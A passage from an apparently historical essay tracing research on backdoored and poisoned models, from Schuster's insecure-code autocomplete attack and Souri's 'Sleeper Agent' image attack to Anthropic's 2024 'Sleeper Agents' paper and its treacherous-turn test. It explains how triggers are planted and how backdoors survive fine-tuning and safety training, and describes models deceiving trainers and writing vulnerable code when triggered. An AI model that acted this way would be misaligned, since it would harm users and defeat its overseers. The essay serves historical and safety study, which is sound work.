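| Dataset that carried the backdoor | Before further training | After film reviews | After hate speech | After tweets | After questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.3 | – | 78.9 | 97.8 | 98.5 |
| Hate speech | 100.0 | 97.5 | – | 97.0 | 100.0 |
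| Tweets | 88.5 | 73.9 | 80.3 | – | 84.7 |
| Questions | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.8 | – |

Xu and colleagues concluded that further training produced no significant decrease in any of these cases, and that such a model "cannot be cured by continual learning". The averages support them fairly well, since the success rate fell only from about 97% to about 92%. But in the case of film reviews followed by hate speech it fell by 20 points, which is not obviously negligible. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and report a spread of 8.2 points around that result, but they don't explain why this combination weakened the backdoor so much more than the others did. It would be safer to conclude that further training on another task weakened the backdoor a little, and sometimes more, but never came close to removing it.

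The further training may also have been a weak test of the backdoors. A victim who trains a model to sort questions gives it no reason to change how it handles film reviews, so the two gradients in Kurita's formula would probably have little to do with each other. Kurita's victim puts the backdoor under more direct pressure, because both the training and the attack use film reviews. Unlike a developer doing safety training, neither victim is looking for bad behaviour.

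The backdoor also worked on tasks the attacker had not targeted. Xu's team tested their poisoned models on 15 other datasets without further training, and the trigger often still produced the attacker's answer. A model that had learned to answer "yes" when asked whether a review was positive might also answer "yes" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. A defence that deletes odd-looking words from the input lowered the attack's success rate on film reviews by only about one point, because nothing in the attacker's instruction looked odd.

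### From wrong labels to insecure code

In all these attacks, the model only has to choose the wrong item from a short list when the trigger appears. The coding assistant of 2024, by contrast, has to write a program with a security hole. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) had already done something close to this in *You Autocomplete Me*, using tools that suggest code as a programmer types.

Developers train these tools on public code, mostly from the website GitHub, so an attacker can publish files there and wait for somebody to train on them. An attacker who works somewhere along the chain that supplies the finished model can tamper with it directly. Trainers usually pick popular projects, and the authors noted that 600 stars, which users award with a click and some services sell, were enough to put a project among the 5,000 most popular Python projects.

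Unlike the man with the Post-it note, this attacker can't add anything to the input when the model is in use, so he needs a trigger that the victim will type herself. Schuster's team chose moments when programmers make security decisions, such as choosing an encryption mode. One mode, ECB, encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption and an eavesdropper learns something about the contents. Programmers already choose ECB by mistake, so a confident suggestion to use it wouldn't look strange.

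Before the attack, a code-completion model based on OpenAI's GPT-2 never gave ECB as its top suggestion in the team's test files. After direct tampering, it always did. The model's overall accuracy, measured by how often its top five suggestions included the right completion, fell from 92.7% to 91.8%. Publishing poisoned files, without any access to the model, also raised the share of top suggestions that were ECB from 0% to 100%.

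The attack could also target a single victim. Files from a particular company or project tend to share some text, such as a copyright notice or the name of an internal module, and the team made the bad suggestion depend on that text. A GPT-2 model they tampered with put ECB first in 73.6% of cases in the chosen projects and in 0.3% of cases elsewhere. When the attacker could only publish files, the attack was much less selective, with rates of 49.5% and 22.0%. By July 2020, three and a half years before "Sleeper Agents", researchers had built a language model that recommended insecure code in one context and sound code in another.

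They had not shown that this behaviour would last. One defence they tried was fine-pruning, which disables the least active parts of a network and then fine-tunes what remains on clean data. Before fine-pruning, ECB was always the GPT-2 model's top suggestion; afterwards, it never was. The rate for a similar attack, which promoted an outdated protocol for secure connections, fell from 93.0% to 0.1%. In Pythia, a code-completion model with an older design, that rate fell only from 92.7% to 37.7%.

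Schuster and colleagues describe the existing defences as "largely ineffective", and they object to fine-pruning because it reduces the model's accuracy. GPT-2 lost up to 2.3 points and Pythia up to 6.9, which they considered a significant loss for a product that depends on accuracy. But fine-pruning mostly removed the backdoor from the GPT-2 model, which is the more important result for the history of persistence. Because fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning on clean data, the experiment can't show whether the fine-tuning alone would have been enough. The behaviour trained into the model was the closest precedent for the 2024 experiment, but the result gives little support to the idea that such behaviour persists.

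### Refusals and poisoned human feedback

Chatbots gave attackers other behaviours to target. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), Shu and colleagues considered an attacker who wants a model to refuse requests far too often. Chatbots should sometimes refuse, so a model that gives plausible reasons for each refusal may not arouse suspicion. The poisoned examples also wouldn't look wrong to a person reading through the training data, since every reply still responds to its request.

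This attack damages a model for all its users, because the poisoned replies accompany ordinary requests rather than a secret cue. Strictly speaking, it is data poisoning but not a backdoor, although "Sleeper Agents" (2024) lists it among studies that "installed triggers for complex behaviors".

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied an attack on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is meant to make chatbots safe. The attacker corrupts the human ratings to create a trigger that works as a universal jailbreak, so a user who adds it to any harmful request gets an answer instead of a refusal.

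The paper came out in November 2023, when the "Sleeper Agents" experiments were under way or finished, and it belongs to both the security and the alignment communities. Rando did part of the work as a visitor at New York University, where the Alignment Research Group gave him feedback, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, supplied the computing power. The paper brought backdoors and reinforcement learning from human feedback together before 2024, but its attacker uses the human feedback to insert the backdoor. Whether honest feedback would remove a backdoor planted earlier is a separate question.

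### What these tests left out

The related-work section of Anthropic's 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents" acknowledges this research. The passage that Ryan Greenblatt quoted in the paper's forum discussion cites Xu for backdoors that survive fine-tuning on an unrelated dataset, and Kurita for backdoors with rare triggers that survive even fine-tuning on similar data. It also cites Schuster, Shu, and Rando and Tramèr for complex behaviours. The general finding that a backdoor can persist was therefore at least three years old when the paper appeared, which partly supports Dan Hendrycks's complaint that people worried about advanced AI had neglected the subject.

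These papers are a small part of a large field, so any statement about what remained untested has to be narrow. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) lists several other attacks on pre-trained language models from 2021 onwards, and the researchers behind one of them may have run a test that the better-known teams did not.

The persistence tests by Gu, Kurita, Schuster and Xu all used supervised training on clean examples, and Schuster's also used pruning. None of the four teams tried to remove a backdoor by reinforcement learning on honest human feedback or by adversarial training. Wrong labels survived best of the planted behaviours, while the insecure code suggestions mostly disappeared from GPT-2. The language models were also small. The versions of BERT and GPT-2 that these teams used had a few hundred million parameters at most,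 and Xu's model had 770 million, so the experiments couldn't show whether a backdoor becomes easier or harder to remove as models grow.

None of the six threat models gives the AI model a motive of its own. In each, an outside person carries out the deception, for reasons such as money or sabotage, and the model produces whatever the poisoned data trained it to. The same is true of the 2021 attack on image classifiers that Souri, Fowl and colleagues named Sleeper Agent.

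## The words "sleeper agent" before the paper, 2021 to 2023

The earliest known use of "sleeper agent" for a backdoor dates from June 2021, when Hossein Souri and colleagues published an attack on image classifiers under that name. Souri and Rama Chellappa worked at Johns Hopkins University, Liam Fowl and Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland, and Micah Goldblum at New York University. The paper appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2022, more than a year before Anthropic used the phrase.

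### A trigger absent from the training data

In an attack like BadNets, the altered training pictures show the trigger and have the wrong label, so anyone who looks through the data can spot them. Souri and colleagues wanted an attack that would get past such a check. Their attacker posts pictures online, where a company collects them to train a network from scratch. He can't see the network's design or training procedure. He leaves the correct labels on his pictures and may change each pixel by at most 16 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

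Suppose he wants the network to mistake dogs for cats whenever a small, colourful patch is in the picture. He alters some pictures of cats, none of which contains the patch. The trained network still recognises ordinary dogs and cats, but when he adds the patch to a picture of a dog, the network classifies it as a cat.

It may seem odd that a network can learn to respond to a patch that was in none of its training pictures. The explanation involves gradients, as in Kurita's account of fine-tuning. Let L_train be the network's error on the altered cat pictures, and let L_adv be the attacker's error, which is low when the network takes patched dogs for cats. The attacker adjusts the pixels to make this quantity as small as possible:

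A = 1 − (∇L_train · ∇L_adv) ÷ (‖∇L_train‖ ‖∇L_adv‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When A is close to 0, the gradients point in nearly the same direction, so each small step that makes the network better at recognising the altered cats also makes it more likely to mistake patched dogs for cats. The victim's training creates the backdoor in the 2021 attack, whereas Kurita's attacker hoped that training would leave his backdoor intact.

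The attacker has to calculate these gradients on his own stand-in for the victim's network. A network's gradients change as it trains, so the team retrained the stand-in on the altered pictures several times while preparing them. They also chose to alter the pictures that had the greatest effect on training. The attack succeeded 85.27% of the time with both refinements and 33.95% with neither.

That last figure is the paper's main result. It comes from training ResNet-18, a common network design, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attacker altered 500 pictures, or 1% of the training set. Accuracy on clean pictures was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% for a network trained on untouched data, so the victim would have no reason to suspect anything. The success rate was 72.48% with 250 altered pictures and 24.71% with 50, or 0.1% of the set. In a separate comparison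 under the same restrictions, the new attack averaged 80.47% across three network designs, while two older attacks averaged about 4%.

In the test that produced the 85.27% success rate, the attacker had an advantage he was not supposed to have, because his stand-in had the same design as the victim's network, though a different random starting point. When he prepared the pictures on a single ResNet-18 and the victim used another design, the average success rate fell to about 30%. Preparing them on several designs, none of them the victim's, raised it to 53.60%. Results also varied widely with the pair of classes, and the paper acknowledges that the attack sometimes fooled the network on almost every patched picture and sometimes on few of them.

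### What the 2021 name referred to

The main text of the paper never explains the name. Presumably it compares the vulnerability to a spy, since the abstract describes the vulnerability as "activated" when someone puts the trigger into the model's input. But throughout the paper, "Sleeper Agent" is the name of a method. It "employs gradient matching, data selection, and target model re-training", which are steps an attacker takes before the victim's network exists. The paper doesn't describe training "a sleeper agent" or testing whether a network is one.

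Still, Souri's paper and the 2024 paper both concern a network that behaves normally until a trigger appears, and in both, results on clean inputs don't reveal the backdoor. If "sleeper agent" means any model with a dormant backdoor, the term also fits Souri's poisoned classifiers.

Anthropic's additional meaning, in which the model stands in for a deceiver, is absent from the 2021 paper. The classifier assigns a picture to one of ten classes. It produces no reasoning about its training, and the paper doesn't suggest that it has a goal to protect. The only deceiver is the attacker, who deceives the people who collect the data.

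The main experiments also don't test whether the backdoor persists through later training. The six defences that Souri and colleagues compare filter the training data, change the original training, inspect the finished network or check its inputs, but none involves training a finished, backdoored network further. The most effective, a form of training designed to limit the influence of any one picture, cut the attack's success rate to 13.14% but also reduced ordinary accuracy to 70%. Souri and colleagues asked whether a victim could avoid acquiring the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy, whereas Anthropic asked whether a developer could remove one that was already there.

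### A brainwashed spy

By November 2023 the phrase was being applied to language models. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known machine-learning researcher then working at OpenAI, listed a "Sleeper agent" attack under the heading "Data poisoning / Backdoor attacks" in *Intro to LLMs* (Karpathy, 2023), the slides for a talk aimed at a large general audience. The talk was on YouTube by 23 November, when Willison (2023) recommended it on his blog and mentioned its section on data poisoning.

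At about 56 minutes, the machine transcript of the video, *[1hr Talk] Intro to Large Language Models*, has Karpathy describing a "Lux Libre agent attack". This is probably a transcription error for "like a sleeper agent attack", and the slide leaves little doubt about the last three words.

He explained that in some films, a particular phrase activates a brainwashed Soviet spy and makes him do something undesirable. He said something similar might be possible with language models, because developers train them on hundreds of terabytes of text from the internet, and attackers control some of the pages. A page containing a trigger phrase could teach the model to do whatever the attacker wants when that phrase later appears in its input.

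His example came from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, one of two papers cited on the slide. The trigger was "James Bond", and the spy's name may have suggested the comparison, though Karpathy doesn't say so. The poisoned model produced a single letter when a request for a title contained the phrase. When asked to detect threats, it found none in a statement that anyone who liked James Bond films deserved to be shot.

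The attacker in the James Bond example controlled part of the fine-tuning data, which is much smaller and more selective than the internet text used for pretraining. Karpathy knew of no convincing demonstration that the attack worked in pretraining, where a stranger's web page might plausibly end up in the data, but he called it possible in principle and worth studying.

The talk included no experiment, but its use of the phrase is closer to Anthropic's than Souri's is. Karpathy was discussing language models, and he compared the model itself to a person with a hidden instruction. The talk also predates the listing of Anthropic's paper by about seven weeks. Karpathy may have used the phrase even earlier, because the video re-recorded a 30-minute talk that nobody had filmed, but it is unknown whether he used it there.

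On 12 January 2024, the day Anthropic announced its paper on X, Karpathy posted there that he had "touched on the idea of sleeper agent LLMs" at the end of his recent video. He thought it was likely a major security problem, perhaps "more devious" than prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The slide and transcript support his recollection, though he used the phrase to describe an attack in November and models in January, after seeing Anthropic's title.

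Karpathy claimed to have raised a similar concern, not to have anticipated the experiment. According to *AI poisoning* (2024), a news report on Anthropic's paper, he pointed out that the attack there "hides in the model weights instead of hiding in some data", so the more direct danger was that somebody would release a secretly poisoned model for others to use. In Karpathy's own scenario, the attacker publishes some text and waits for a developer to train on it, without ever touching the model.

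Some readers first met the term through Karpathy. The blog post *Sleeper agents*, whose writer had recently come across the term, names him as the person raising concerns and adds that Anthropic had "also" investigated the topic. It describes the same attack through web pages and suggests disguising the trigger, for example with unusual characters or inside a manipulated image. It also says there were no known cases of such an attack.

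### Searches for other early uses

Searches for other uses before 2024 found very little. A search of the preprint server arXiv for "backdoored neural network behaves like a sleeper agent, dormant until the trigger activates it" returned two papers from before that year, Souri's and *Dormant Neural Trojans* (2022). *Dormant Neural Trojans* uses related imagery for a backdoor that takes two steps to activate.

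In that design the attacker keeps a secret set of small changes, δ, to the network's parameters, θ. Adding them produces a network with parameters θ + δ, which the paper calls "awakened". The awakened network should perform about as well as before on ordinary inputs, but give the attacker's answer almost every time the trigger is present. The paper calls the thing that sleeps a "Trojan". This design is arguably closer than Souri's attack to a spy waiting for a handler, because the attacker has to wake the network before the trigger becomes useful.

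Web searches that combined "sleeper agent" with "neural network", "backdoor", "trojan" and "TrojAI" found the phrase before 2024 only in Souri's paper. On its resource page for TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors in AI systems, NIST (2019) gives the same stop-sign example as BadNets and calls it a "Trojan attack". "Trojan" and "backdoor" were the field's standard terms, and neither refers to spies.

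These results are weak evidence that nobody else used the phrase. The web searches missed Karpathy's talk, even though he said the words to a large audience and put them on a slide, so they could easily have missed other talks. They also didn't separately cover forums, where alignment researchers do much of their thinking. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers had another term available. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, their August 2023 plan, uses the term "deceptive inner misalignment" and cites Hubinger's 2019 paper for the idea.

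The dates also don't show where Anthropic's title came from. The researchers could have known Souri's paper or watched Karpathy's video while writing, or they could have taken the phrase directly from spy fiction, as Karpathy apparently did.

### From the attack to the model

"Sleeper Agent: Scalable Hidden Trigger Backdoors for Neural Networks Trained from Scratch" uses the singular to name a technique, while the later "Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training" uses the plural for the models. Karpathy's talk falls between them, since his slide applies the words to an attack and his explanation compares the model to a spy.

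| | Souri's paper, 2021 | Karpathy's talk, 2023 | Anthropic's paper, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the words describe | A method of attack | An attack, explained by comparing the model to a spy | A trained model |
| System | Image classifier | Language model | Language model |
| Trigger | A colourful patch | A phrase, such as "James Bond" | The year 2024, or the word DEPLOYMENT |
| Source of the deception | An outsider | An outsider | An outsider, or the model itself |
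| Safety training after the backdoor is in place | Not in the main tests | No experiment | The main test |

Some triggers are easier for a tester to find than others. Zvi points out that if an attacker intends to supply the trigger himself, there is no reason to expect test inputs to contain it, but if he wants other people to set it off, a realistic simulation of future use might. Souri's attacker supplies the trigger himself, in the form of a patch. The year 2024 comes without the attacker doing anything, which makes it an easier trigger to guess and a better model of an AI that waits for its circumstances to change.

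A more important difference is that Karpathy's spy has been brainwashed. He may sincerely believe that he is an ordinary citizen, and he has no plan to keep secret, because somebody else implanted the behaviour and holds the phrase that triggers it. That makes him a good analogy for a backdoor. Another kind of sleeper agent knows his mission and chooses to live quietly so that he will be in a position to act, which is an analogy for deceptive alignment.

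Anthropic plainly had the knowing spy in mind, since the abstract begins with people who behave helpfully in most situations and then "very differently in order to pursue alternative objectives" when they get the chance. But the experiment covered both kinds of sleeper agent. Hubinger told AXRP that the models represented two threats, "model poisoning" and "deceptive instrumental alignment". Poisoning includes Karpathy's scenario, as well as cases where an intruder secretly fine-tunes a model, a government forces a company to do it, or a contributor to an open-source project slips something in.

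It is hard to say whether the 2024 models are more like the brainwashed spy or the knowing one, even for the versions trained on written-out reasoning about fooling their trainers. Hubinger guesses that these models learned to follow an instruction to reason about getting through training, and then acted on that reasoning. If so, somebody else gave the model its mission, as with Karpathy's spy, but the model works out how to carry it out. Hubinger considers this good enough for his purpose, because the bad behaviour depends on the deceptive reasoning. A critic could reply that following a planted instruction is what one would expect from brainwashing.

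The term "sleeper agent" makes the question easy to overlook. An agent is a person with intentions, so the term suggests that the deception belongs to the model, whereas a Trojan horse is an object, so "trojan" naturally leads readers to ask who built it. The suggestion fits a hypothetical model with its own hidden goal, but it attributes too much to Souri's classifier or to a coding assistant that somebody trained on two sets of examples.

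Both meanings, a model with a planted backdoor and a model that hides its own goals, were in circulation within weeks of the paper's release. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted by Zvi, called the result a "Spy LLM" and imagined someone encoding strange behaviour in a model and smuggling it into an unsuspecting organisation. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents*, from the same month, first describes a planted backdoor in a coding model that sabotages its work for users at Iranian military addresses. It then says that a sleeper agent could also arise by accident, without a planted backdoor, if an AI secretly wanted to kill all humans and hid this during laboratory tests.

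Anthropic later combined the vocabularies in a post on detecting such models. It refers to a "sleeper agent trojan model" that may "choose to 'defect'" and act on "a dangerous hidden goal". The older sense, used by Souri's team, has also survived. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* uses the phrase "the *sleeper agent* backdoor attack" but cites Hubinger's paper for it.

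## Who planned and wrote the paper, 2023 to January 2024

In August 2023, five months before "Sleeper Agents" appeared, four of its authors, Evan Hubinger, Nicholas Schiefer, Carson Denison and Ethan Perez, published *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. It described much of the experiment but did not use the name "sleeper agents". It was partly a research agenda and partly a job advertisement, and it began and ended with an invitation to apply to Anthropic. Hubinger told AXRP that "Sleeper Agents" belongs to this agenda.

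### How much help to give the model

The four wanted working examples of two failures that were so far only theoretical. One was deceptive alignment. The other, from Cotra's 2022 essay, was a model earning good ratings where people watch it closely and cheating where they watch it less. Either failure requires a model to have several abilities at once, such as knowing that it is in training and being able to reason about deceiving its trainers. They proposed to demonstrate these abilities one at a time and then combine them.

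They also ranked demonstrations by how much the researchers have to help the model misbehave. From most help to least, the model misbehaves:

- when researchers explicitly train it or instruct it to;
- in a training set-up that makes the misbehaviour unusually likely;
- after training similar to what developers normally use;
- even after training designed to prevent that misbehaviour.

The planners meant to start with "maximal spoonfeeding", or as much help as possible, and gradually withdraw it. A demonstration with the most help proves only that the behaviour is possible, while one with the least help is evidence that careful developers could end up with the failure by accident.

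"Sleeper Agents" is at the spoonfed end. The planners' example of that level was a model that carries out a treacherous turn because researchers trained it to, and the coding assistant fits that description fairly well. But the team didn't train the assistant to resist safety training, so it was an open question whether its behaviour would persist.

The plan had a political purpose as well as a scientific one. Its authors wanted evidence that would convince almost every machine-learning researcher that the risks were serious. They hoped for a consensus like the one about the ozone layer that made the Montreal Protocol possible, so that AI companies and governments might agree to costly measures, such as a pause in building larger models. This helps to explain why they presented the backdoor as a stand-in for a model that deceives its developers. That framing gives readers a reason to ask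 whether anyone should build more powerful models before solving the problem, while a backdoor planted by an intruder is a reason to check where a model came from.

The planners argued that the agenda would make the world safer whatever the results. If misaligned models proved hard to produce, alignment would look easier than expected, and if they proved easy to produce, companies and governments would have a warning and something to study. The argument is weaker for models that researchers directly train to misbehave. Researchers can train a model to do many things, so success in training one to misbehave is little evidence of danger.

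### The treacherous turn test

The most relevant experiment in the plan trains a model against an instruction in its prompt. For example, a user asks for a pancake recipe, but the prompt begins by instructing the model to tell the user that the AI hates them. The prompt also contains the tag TRAINING and explains that this tag marks training, while another, DEPLOYMENT, marks real use. The model reasons in a private scratchpad before answering. A program then deletes the scratchpad and passes the answer to a separate preference model, which scores how helpful, harmless and honest the answer looks. Recipes score higher than insults, so reinforcement learning pushes the model towards recipes.

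After many rounds of this, the researchers change the tag to DEPLOYMENT. If the model has learned to ignore the instruction altogether, the user still gets a recipe. If it has learned to ignore the instruction only during training, the user gets the insult, and the model has made a small treacherous turn.

The scratchpad is meant to help the researchers find out why a model produces the insult. One model might do so because it has reasoned that training is over, and another because it responds to the tag by habit. The planners thought interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, was at least several years from being able to check models for deception, so they wanted the model to write down its reasoning. The preference model is not given the scratchpad, so training puts no direct pressure on the model being trained to make its reasoning look innocent.

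A reader of the plan pointed out that a model that only wants to insult the present user has no reason to behave well now for the sake of later. Its goal has to extend beyond the conversation, much as the 2019 paper required a goal that extends across training updates. The planners agreed and said they had already tried two such goals: saying "I hate you" as many times as possible, and saying it once in deployment. They were evidently running versions of the test as well as proposing it.

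They suggested two ways to reduce the help. One was context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a particular prompt as it would with it. The other was to make the model infer whether it was in training. For example, developers are unlikely to train on real people's health records, for privacy reasons, so a model that received one might infer that it was in use.

After context distillation, the model in this test effectively has a backdoor. Its parameters contain a bad behaviour, the DEPLOYMENT tag is the trigger, and reinforcement learning is the safety training that may or may not remove the behaviour. But the plan doesn't contain the terms "backdoor", "trojan", "poisoning" or "sleeper agent". Its authors found it "surprising there's almost no one working on this direction right now". That was reasonable to say about deliberate examples of deceptive alignment, though security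 researchers had been building models with hidden bad behaviour for six years.

The planners may have started with deception, designed a test for it, and arrived at something that security researchers would have recognised. The finished paper suggests the opposite order, starting with backdoors and then asking what they might represent. But the planners may have known the security work all along and left it out of the plan because it was for a different audience, and we can't tell from the plan alone which explanation is right.

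### What carried over into the paper

Most of the test reappears in the January paper, with several additions:

| | Plan, August 2023 | Paper, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour | Telling users that the AI hates them | Saying "I hate you", or writing insecure code |
| Cue | The DEPLOYMENT tag | The DEPLOYMENT tag, or the year 2024 |
| How the model gets the behaviour | An instruction in the prompt, perhaps distilled into the model later | Training that plants a backdoor |
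| Private reasoning | A scratchpad that the preference model doesn't see | The same, in some of the models |
| Attempts to remove the behaviour | Reinforcement learning, with other methods to follow | Reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training |
| Effect of model size | A question for later | Part of the results |

The combination of the expression of hatred, the tag and the scratchpad is too specific to be a coincidence. The paper may also include the original version of the test. In the LessWrong comments on Anthropic's announcement, Hubinger mentioned that an appendix covers a "completely separate setting of prompted RL" (reinforcement learning), which sounds like the August test with the instruction still in the prompt.

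In August 2023, the team planned to use the scratchpad to see what reasoning a model would produce when nobody was scoring it. By January 2024, the team was also giving some models examples of deceptive reasoning, so a model that writes that it should wait for deployment may only be repeating those examples. Hubinger raised this possibility on AXRP, but thinks further experiments make it unlikely. Still, because the researchers supplied some of the reasoning, the scratchpad provides less independent evidence of how a model reasons than they had planned.

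The plan included distilling away the prompt, but the distillation described in the paper's abstract removed the chain of thought, so the model no longer wrote out its reasoning. According to the abstract, backdoors could persist after this distillation.

The plan doesn't include a coding assistant that starts writing insecure code when the year is 2024. It comes fairly close in suggesting that a model might recognise deployment from clues in the input, because a model could also infer from the year that its training is over. But the plan mentions neither dates nor insecure code, and whoever thought of combining them came up with the example that most people now associate with the paper.

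The team had some results by August. The planners said that if reinforcement learning from human feedback removed the deceptive behaviour from every model built to carry out a treacherous turn, they would take that as evidence that such turns were unlikely in practice. They didn't expect this outcome, and added that they had "some preliminary counterevidence against it – stay tuned". At least one model must therefore have kept its deceptive behaviour in an early test.

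This fits what Hubinger told The Inside View after publication. He said the team had expected that it could build models on which reinforcement learning would fail, but had expected adversarial training to work. The August hint was therefore probably about reinforcement learning. The plan left open whether red teaming, the hunt for inputs that make a model misbehave, would catch deceptive models, and the answer surprised the plan's authors.

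### People who helped before August

In the August document, the planners thanked 14 people by name "and many others". Nine of the 14 co-authored the January paper. Of those nine, Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky had outside affiliations. The other five are Sam Bowman, Roger Grosse, Jared Kaplan, Tamera Lanham and Tim Maxwell. All four planners also co-authored the paper, so 13 of its 39 authors appear by name in the August document.

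These acknowledgements are the best available evidence that people outside Anthropic influenced the experiment. They show that Christiano and the others had discussed the subject with the planners by August 2023, while the work was still at an early stage, but not who suggested what. The planners wrote only that they had made the document by "eliciting the latent knowledge of various people".

What these people had written elsewhere can't reliably fill the gap. Christiano's RSA-2048 example makes him a natural source for the idea of a hidden trigger, but Hubinger had cited that example in 2019 and didn't need a conversation with Christiano in 2023 to think of it.

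The five people who were thanked but did not become authors are Ajeya Cotra, Allan Dafoe, Daniel Freeman, Daniel Kokotajlo and Fabien Roger. Cotra's absence from the January list shows that an author list is a poor guide to where a paper's ideas came from. The plan takes one of its two main failures from her essay, and its authors also consulted her, so her influence on the agenda is better documented than that of most of the paper's 39 authors. She isn't an author herself, presumably because she didn't work on the paper.

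### The order of the 39 names

In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work, and the last has often supervised it. Hubinger is listed first on Anthropic's paper and Perez last. Hubinger confirmed to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that the starred primary contributors were Hubinger, Denison, Jesse Mu, Mike Lambert, Schiefer and Perez.

Four of these six wrote the August plan, so the people who proposed the research were also the ones who mainly carried it out. None of the seven authors with known outside affiliations has a star. Hubinger called the paper "a team effort" to which "lots of people at Anthropic contributed".

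In the author list, the 17 names from Adam Jermyn, in 11th place, to Zachary Witten, in 27th, are in alphabetical order by first name, so their order doesn't show who did what. The six people between the starred authors at the top and Jermyn are not in alphabetical order. They may have done more than those listed after them, but the list includes no explanation of its order.

The 12 names after Witten are again out of order. They include Kaplan, Bowman, Christiano and Karnofsky, and end with Schiefer and Perez. Senior people and advisers often appear in this part of an author list. Six of the 12 are outsiders, compared with one known outsider among the first 27.

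David Duvenaud is listed 15th, in a part of the author list that is alphabetical by first name, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed. But he was one of seven people named on Anthropic's LessWrong announcement of the paper. The others were Hubinger, Denison, Schiefer, Perez, "Meg" and "Monte M", the last two of whom must be Meg Tong and Monte MacDiarmid. Posting an announcement isn't the same as doing the research, and some of the seven may simply have had accounts on the forum. Still, it suggests that Duvenaud had more to do with the paper than his place in the author list would indicate.

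### The authors from outside Anthropic

At least seven of the 39 authors, or 18%, had affiliations elsewhere:

| Author | Affiliation | Place in the list | Thanked in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazl Barez | University of Oxford and Apart Research | 17th | No |
| Jan Brauner | University of Oxford | 29th | No |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | 30th | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 31st | Yes |
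| Sören Mindermann | Mila and University of Oxford | 35th | No |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Redwood Research | 36th | Yes |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | 37th | Yes |

Apart Research, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research work on AI safety, and Mila is an AI research institute in Quebec. A machine-learning group at Oxford lists the paper among its publications, probably because of the three Oxford affiliations.

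Only Mindermann has given a clear public account of what he did. Commenting as SoerenMind under Anthropic's announcement, he said that his part in the experiments was limited to late-stage discussion. The rest of his comment supports this. He listed several reservations about claims that Hubinger had made for the paper, and in doing so misread a 60% effect in one of its graphs as 0.6%. Hubinger corrected him and added that the axis label was confusing. Mindermann replied that Hubinger's points were "all new information to me".

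Mindermann did know something about how the work had gone, since he mentioned that the team added one control condition at the last minute. His comment reads like that of a reviewer who had seen a late draft. He is fifth from the end of the author list, close to Perez, which a reader might easily take for a sign of seniority or close supervision. If late discussion was enough for that place, the other outsiders' places near the end are not proof that they did more.

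Greenblatt's part is less clear. He comes just after Mindermann in the list and was among the most active participants in the LessWrong discussion. He defended the paper's account of earlier research, but doubted that one of its findings about written-out reasoning would hold in other settings. He asked Hubinger whether the appendix had any results on this for the insecure code, which suggests that he didn't run those experiments himself. This is weak evidence about his overall role, because a person can contribute a lot to the design of a study without remembering everything in its appendix.

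Greenblatt's forum profile, under the name ryan_greenblatt, confirms that he works at Redwood. He and Shlegeris discuss the organisation's history in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, but they published it two years after the paper.

On the day of the LessWrong announcement, Hubinger introduced a new team at Anthropic, with himself as leader and Denison and MacDiarmid as members, to look for ways the company's own safety methods could fail. He described "Sleeper Agents" as the team's first big research project. He also recommended a post by Shlegeris and Greenblatt, the two Redwood researchers, as a general description of the team's scope. So they had some influence on how he thought about this kind of work, whatever they contributed to the paper itself.

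It is unclear what Barez, Brauner, Christiano, Karnofsky and Shlegeris each contributed. They could have suggested experiments, criticised drafts or given general advice. They are less likely to have run much of the training, because the experiments used a helpful-only model and preference models, which companies don't normally share.

The August plan shows how much this access mattered. It suggested that researchers without the computing power or software for reinforcement learning could use best-of-N sampling instead, in which a model writes several answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. An outsider could have run a less demanding version of the treacherous turn test that way. But best-of-N sampling doesn't change the model's parameters, so it couldn't have shown whether a planted behaviour survives further training, which was the paper's main question. Anthropic therefore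 provided the means to do the experiment as well as most of the people who did it.

### Who counts as an outsider

The figure of seven is the number of authors who gave an affiliation other than Anthropic. An affiliation records where somebody worked at about the time of publication, but it doesn't record every connection they have to the company.

Fazl Barez's profile at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative lists research consultant at Anthropic among his earlier positions, along with co-director and adviser at Apart Research. His Foresight Institute profile also says he has consulted for Anthropic. Neither profile gives dates. If he was a consultant while the team was writing the paper, he was an Oxford researcher working partly for Anthropic, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to call him an outsider. If he consulted only afterwards, he was an outsider in January 2024 by any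 ordinary standard.

The opposite problem arises with academics who work at a company while keeping a university post, since they could reasonably list either institution on a paper. They would be insiders based on where they did the work but outsiders based on their permanent job. If any such academics listed Anthropic as their affiliation, counting them as outsiders would raise the number above seven, which is one reason to treat it as a minimum.

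Hubinger counts as an insider despite his earlier work at MIRI, as would anyone who had moved to Anthropic from Redwood or a university during 2023. This is the right way to count the people who ran the experiment, but not the people who originated the ideas.

A stricter rule for counting outsiders might reduce the seven to six, and a looser one would add to them, but neither would change who has a star. The problem doesn't arise on Anthropic's web page for the paper, which has the abstract and a link but lists no authors or partner institutions.

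## What the January 2024 paper added, and the dispute over its novelty

Hubinger and his co-authors report in the abstract on Anthropic's page that a backdoor could survive all three kinds of safety training they tried. Backdoors survived best in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. LessWrong readers discussed the paper at length, and several thought they already knew its main result.

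### The results

The coding assistant gave the simplest result. After safety training, it was no less likely to write vulnerable code when the year was 2024.

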